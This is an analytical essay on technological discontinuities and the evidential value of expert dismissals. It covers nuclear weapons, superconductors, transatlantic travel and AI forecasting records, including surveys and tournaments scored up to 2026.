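Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) distinguishes the jump in explosive power from the chain reaction. Adding uranium to a nuclear pile (an early reactor) does very little until the pile reaches a critical mass. The reaction can then grow much faster than people could build the pile. Yudkowsky has used this as an analogy for an AI that becomes good enough to improve itself. But conventional explosives also work by chain reactions, so chain reactions alone can't explain why nuclear bombs were thousands of times more powerful. The main reason is that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Grace sees no obvious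 equivalent of that gap in AI.

Grace suggests in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) that critical mass may have contributed to the jump, because it made it hard to start with a nuclear bomb only slightly better than TNT. One commenter replied that weak nuclear devices are quite possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another pointed out that the Davy Crockett was also small, so it was less of an exception in power per pound. In any case, physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Grace calculates that even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over that whole period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

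Surprise among experts need not come at the same time as the jump. Fission surprised physicists in the winter of 1938–39, although Szilard had already thought of the chain reaction. The jump in explosive power came in 1945. By then, as Ord points out, all five major powers in the war had tried to build the bomb, and its importance had been clear from the start. The explosion over Hiroshima amazed the public, but it can't have been much of a surprise to the people who had worked towards it for years.

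Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, followed a similar pattern. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit, which was surprising mainly because nobody expected a ceramic to do so. The discovery was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, and AI Impacts did not judge it a robust jump. The large jump came the next year, when a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin. By then physicists already knew the old limit was in doubt.

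The intercontinental ballistic missile brought a predictable jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. A missile's engines fire only at the start and it coasts the rest of the way, so it must go very fast to travel far. Grace calculates that it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic even at its narrowest. In 1945 the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of Atlantic crossings flew at 288 knots. Rocket speeds had been rising more quickly than plane speeds, but rockets did not count in the record until one could cross the ocean, so the first crossing was bound to raise the record sharply. Anyone who plotted rocket speeds separately could have predicted this, and perhaps roughly when it would happen.

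The speed of transatlantic travel jumped for a similar reason in 1919. Planes had been improving for sixteen years, but none could cross the ocean nonstop. The first one that did was about four times as fast as the best liner. A newspaper had offered a large prize and several teams were preparing to attempt the crossing, so the success can hardly have shocked people in aviation.

Other jumps had little to do with what experts thought possible. The *Great Eastern* existed largely because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it, and it lost money for years. Grace suspects that the Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

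### Has anyone measured the surprise?

In his reply to Aird, Kokotajlo proposed going through AI Impacts' list and checking how much each jump had surprised people at the time. AI Impacts chose the cases because they broke a trend, so the sample should be less biased than the handful that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell cite. Aird liked the idea but thought at least some versions would be hard to carry out. AI Impacts had planned to record whether people anticipated each jump and how many years ahead governments saw it coming, but it appears never to have filled in the answers.

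The closest evidence comes from a later essay by Rick Korzekwa, who also worked on the investigation. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, he reports that nearly every time he looked closely at a major advance, the relevant experts had disagreed substantially about which methods would work, right up until one method worked. For example, Alexander Fleming insisted that penicillin was suitable only for surface infections while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain were developing it as an injection. Korzekwa cites the teams racing to fly the Atlantic as an exception, because they do not seem to have disagreed about anything major.

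If experts disagree until the last moment, a single confident dismissal is weak evidence, because some equally qualified person may well think the opposite. But Korzekwa looked for disagreement among people already working on the problem, and he did not record how many years away they thought success was. He says that he has not checked the pattern rigorously and that uncertainty is hard to assess in retrospect. He also looked only at technologies that eventually worked. Nobody seems to have carried out Kokotajlo's proposal, so we have estimates of how often technologies jump ahead of their trends but not of how often those jumps surprise specialists.

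### A less selected sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer estimate of how often technologies jump ahead of their trend. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not been looking for discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

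Sempere then assumed that about a third of the big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' test for being large and robust. That leaves 4 out of 50 technologies, which he rounded to about 10%. Among technologies that did have a big discontinuity, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests that a technology that jumps at all has roughly a 1% chance of jumping each year, and that technologies in general have about a 0.1% chance.

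Sempere's yearly figure matches AI Impacts' figure but does not independently confirm it, because he took his one-third from their results. He also counted whole technologies over the last few centuries, while AI Impacts counted single measures over much longer periods. His sample is less selected, but his method is more subjective, and he warned that his interest in discontinuities might make him see too many. But he thought AI Impacts' test was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

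A researcher from AI Impacts replied that Sempere's one-third might be slightly low. Of seven technologies that both projects had examined and Sempere thought had a big jump, AI Impacts had found a large robust discontinuity in three. The researcher was more worried that some of Sempere's categories were as broad as robotics, because a broad field may contain a jump even if most technologies within it never have one. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. This counts against the worry, although the sample is small.

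Another commenter doubted that the distinction was useful, because a few specialists may see steady improvement where everyone else experiences a shock. The commenter suggested it might be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and the people who make their decisions. Sempere answered that he had considered more than smooth graphs. For example, he had counted radar as a discontinuity, even though engineers improved it through several versions, because it progressed so fast and quickly made German submarines less effective.

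### Jumps and acceleration in AI

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no discontinuity in either. It tracked the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump it noticed, around 2007, equaled about five years of earlier progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of its trend. But that trend was based on just two years of earlier results, so it is weak evidence of smooth progress. Both datasets also end before today's large language models.

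Sempere thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. Partly for this reason, he raised his estimate for AI from 10% to about 30%, though he admitted he had no principled way of doing so. A commenter objected that OpenAI had spent more money to follow a known relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts text. Another replied that smooth progress in predicting text could still produce a jump in an ability that matters more, such as writing code, but agreed that GPT-3 probably had not produced one.

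A forecast can also fail without any jump if progress speeds up. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the annual rise in land speed records went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. AI Impacts still found no discontinuity relative to steady growth across all the records, because the new records came so close together.

AI Impacts' measure is not designed to detect a change of rate like this. If AI models began to improve twice as fast as before, they would move another year ahead of the old trend every year. No single model would be close to ten years ahead of the last, so none would count as a discontinuity. But if an expert had correctly extrapolated from the earlier rate that some ability was ten years away, it would arrive in five.

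## Whether expert dismissal is evidence of anything

How seriously to take a dismissal depends on how many times more often experts say "decades away" when a technology is decades away than when it is two years away. This number is the dismissal's likelihood ratio.

Suppose a listener starts with an 80% chance that the technology is decades away, or odds of four to one. If experts dismiss it 90% of the time when it is far off but only 30% of the time when it is near, a dismissal triples those odds to twelve to one, or 92%. If experts would still dismiss it 80% of the time when it is near, a dismissal multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, which raises the chance to 82%.

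An expert's dismissals can be mostly right and still provide no evidence that a technology is far off. If 80% of the technologies are far off and the expert is equally likely to dismiss near and distant ones, 80% of the dismissals will be right. When nearly everyone in a field is dismissive, an expert who isn't may be more informative. If 99% of experts dismiss a distant technology and 90% dismiss a near one, a dismissal is weak evidence, but a refusal to dismiss is ten times as likely when the technology is near.

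### Yudkowsky's case for a ratio near 1

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who say a breakthrough is fifty years away are usually thinking "I don't see how to do it", and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He granted that people who said flight was decades away were right while it still was, but argued that people at the time could not tell those years from the last few before it was achieved. He suspected that even the best forecasters said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" in both periods.

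Yudkowsky also argued that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, while a typical expert judges from average knowledge. But he conceded that, three months before his reactor started, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was distant, because he could see how to build the reactor. For people inside the leading project, then, the ratio must rise well above 1 near the end. An outsider may not know who those people are, especially if the project is secret. Yudkowsky thought useful predictions of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

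He also argues that experts judge by today's tools. He asked on Twitter how many years ago the whole field could do no more with neural networks than one computer science graduate can now do in a week. The most common answer was five. He thought Rutherford had made the same mistake, since physicists in 1933 had to split atoms by laborious bombardment. That comparison is doubtful because Rutherford's objection was about energy, and it would have applied to proton beams even if the bombardment had been effortless.

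Yudkowsky suspected that most experts had no model of future progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later an unexpected advance raised scores on the schemas, though not to 80%, and Yudkowsky gave the second panellist credit for leaving a margin.

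His best evidence is a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, answered the same question about every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Since a change of wording can add 77 years, the number of decades in an expert's dismissal is weak evidence of how far away the technology is.

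### What experts know about obstacles

The same researchers did better on narrower questions. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* checks their predictions for specific tasks, such as transcribing speech, against what AI could do by February 2023. The researchers had expected AI to manage nine of the tasks by then, and it had managed ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.21. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score, so the dates contained some information.

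The margin is thin, however. The scorer calculated that counting one disputed milestone, writing a good high-school essay, would have worsened the score to 0.24. A commenter who had been working on a similar project was much less impressed by the 2022 follow-up survey. As Yudkowsky's argument predicts, experts in that survey still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had already reached.

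Experts can also give reasons, and a listener can check what those reasons cover. The physicists who rejected cold fusion pointed to missing neutrons, an objection that applied directly to the claimed result. Rutherford's energy argument of 1933 ruled out power from proton beams, but it did not cover neutrons or a reaction that supplies its own projectiles. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, so a careful listener could have noticed the gap. Noticing it would have shown that Rutherford's argument was no reason to think atomic power impossible, but not that atomic power was near.

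His reply to Wells in 1914 was an even weaker argument, because he said only that nobody had any evidence that people could speed up radioactive decay, which is close to "I don't see how to do it". According to Yudkowsky, the heads of AI laboratories gave similar reasons in 2017 for thinking AGI was distant: they did not know how to build it, found current work very hard, and saw every day how stupid their systems were. None of these reasons identifies anything that would delay AGI for decades.

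A listener can apply this test without knowing how often dismissals fail, but finding what an argument leaves out may take the same insight as making the discovery. Many physicists knew about neutrons in 1933, but it was Szilard who thought of the chain reaction.

### Grace's reply

Yudkowsky took the "fire alarm" in his title from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed questionnaires. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky inferred that people are afraid of looking panicky, that a fire alarm works by making it acceptable to leave, and that nothing will do this for AGI.

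In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replies that people do not usually wait for an alarm. Somebody mentions a worry, others look into it, and concern grows or fades as they compare impressions. Worries about recombinant DNA began with a few people who disliked certain experiments, and grew until scientists held a conference at Asilomar. Some people opposed these worries to the end. Grace expects the evidence about AI and the public discussion of it to keep changing until AGI arrives. She therefore advises people to judge from the evidence and correct for any pressure to seem relaxed, instead of assuming that they will never be able to tell.

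Her essay is mainly about how groups respond to danger, but it has two opposite implications for dismissals. If the evidence keeps changing, experts should become less dismissive as a technology approaches, which would raise the ratio. If they are embarrassed to sound worried, their public statements will change less than their private estimates, which would lower it. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commenter wrote that things would look very different if everybody knew such remarks meant a 10% chance of AGI, but doubted that the experts' real estimates were anywhere near that high.

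Grace is unsure how strong the embarrassment is, or whether it always discourages caution. Among other things, she suggests choosing measurable benchmarks for AI early, before anyone has a social reason to interpret them one way or the other.

### Why old forecasts settle so little

Estimating the ratio from history would require dismissals made shortly before a technology arrived and others made decades before. The available records are poorly suited to this. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more. He found it difficult to learn much from them, and noted that both optimists and pessimists about forecasting usually argue from a few examples.

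Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests but do nothing else would count. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Being right half the time is ideal calibration for someone who was 50% sure of each forecast, but a bad result for someone who was 90% sure. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were, and a forecaster could get a perfect record by dismissing only easy targets such as time machines.

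Studies by the political scientist Philip Tetlock avoid most of these problems, but the results he published in 2005 mostly covered forecasts of five years or less. Muehlhauser had not found any study that avoided them for a large and varied set of longer forecasts.

Most of the old forecasts that people have scored predicted that something would happen. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate, while Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95%. They also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". The panel did not score those ten, which would have been more useful here because they were dismissals.

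In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy discussed a scoring of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged that the record of futurists seemed fine. He added that AI forecasters now have more to work with, including surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours. One critic guessed that this made their predictions worse, because people who write such reports care more about looking respectable than about being right. Another reader replied that the novelists had a much larger bias towards being entertaining. Neither had scores for the modern forecasts, so both were guessing. Novelists' predictions about what the future will contain are also a poor test of whether specialists are right about what they rule out.

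### AI forecasts written down in advance

More recent forecasts about AI avoid several of these problems, because people agreed on the questions and gave probabilities before anyone knew the answers. The largest set comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

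| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on better language models, so underestimating those models once would be enough to get every question wrong. The table is therefore strong evidence that the forecasters made one large mistake, but only weak evidence that they make such mistakes habitually.

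The experts thought these results were about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, which suggests that knowing the field helped. But the experts were still too cautious. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, they had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2030.

A likelihood ratio also requires the probabilities people gave to events that did not happen. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that never occurred, so low probabilities were often justified. Participants were also too optimistic about at least one technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat a simple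 rule that extended the current trend.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances those leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

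Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The gap was even larger for original mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and in October it reported solutions to, or progress on, hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's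 remark could be listed alongside Rutherford's, but it would be just as hand-picked, which is less of a problem for the survey.

### Forecasts that were too high

Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out a group that did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had a professional or academic background in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, expecting 88% when AI reached about 81%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. However, they underestimated the annualised revenue of leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

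Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

Some public predictions did much worse. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged four of them wrong. The four included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Hinton made the claim about radiologists, and has since admitted that his predictions about jobs were wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026). The site picks the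 most publicized predictions, so their success rate of one in five doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general.

Forecasters also haven't always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The recent underestimates may partly reflect a period of unusually rapid progress. Todd attributes many of his own underestimates to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

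### From benchmarks to longer-range questions

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may also be underestimating how soon AGI will arrive, but the scores alone do not show it. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. One reason is that two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect AI to pass every test and still think it will take decades to automate most work, because most work lacks the clear instructions and quick feedback that tests have.

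AI's economic effects give that view some support. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd they were right. But use of AI at work has grown faster than most of them expected. They thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

How much a benchmark result should weaken a dismissal depends on the expert's reasons. An expert who called AGI distant because AI could not do original mathematics has lost that reason and should expect AGI sooner. The same results are much less of a problem for an expert who always expected AI to master mathematics long before it could run a company. If an expert gave no reason, the listener can check only the date.

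One of the tournament's questions will directly test a dismissal in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he affirms it, both groups will have given a low probability to something less than eight years away. If he doesn't, their caution will look justified, but AGI could still be either two years or several decades away.
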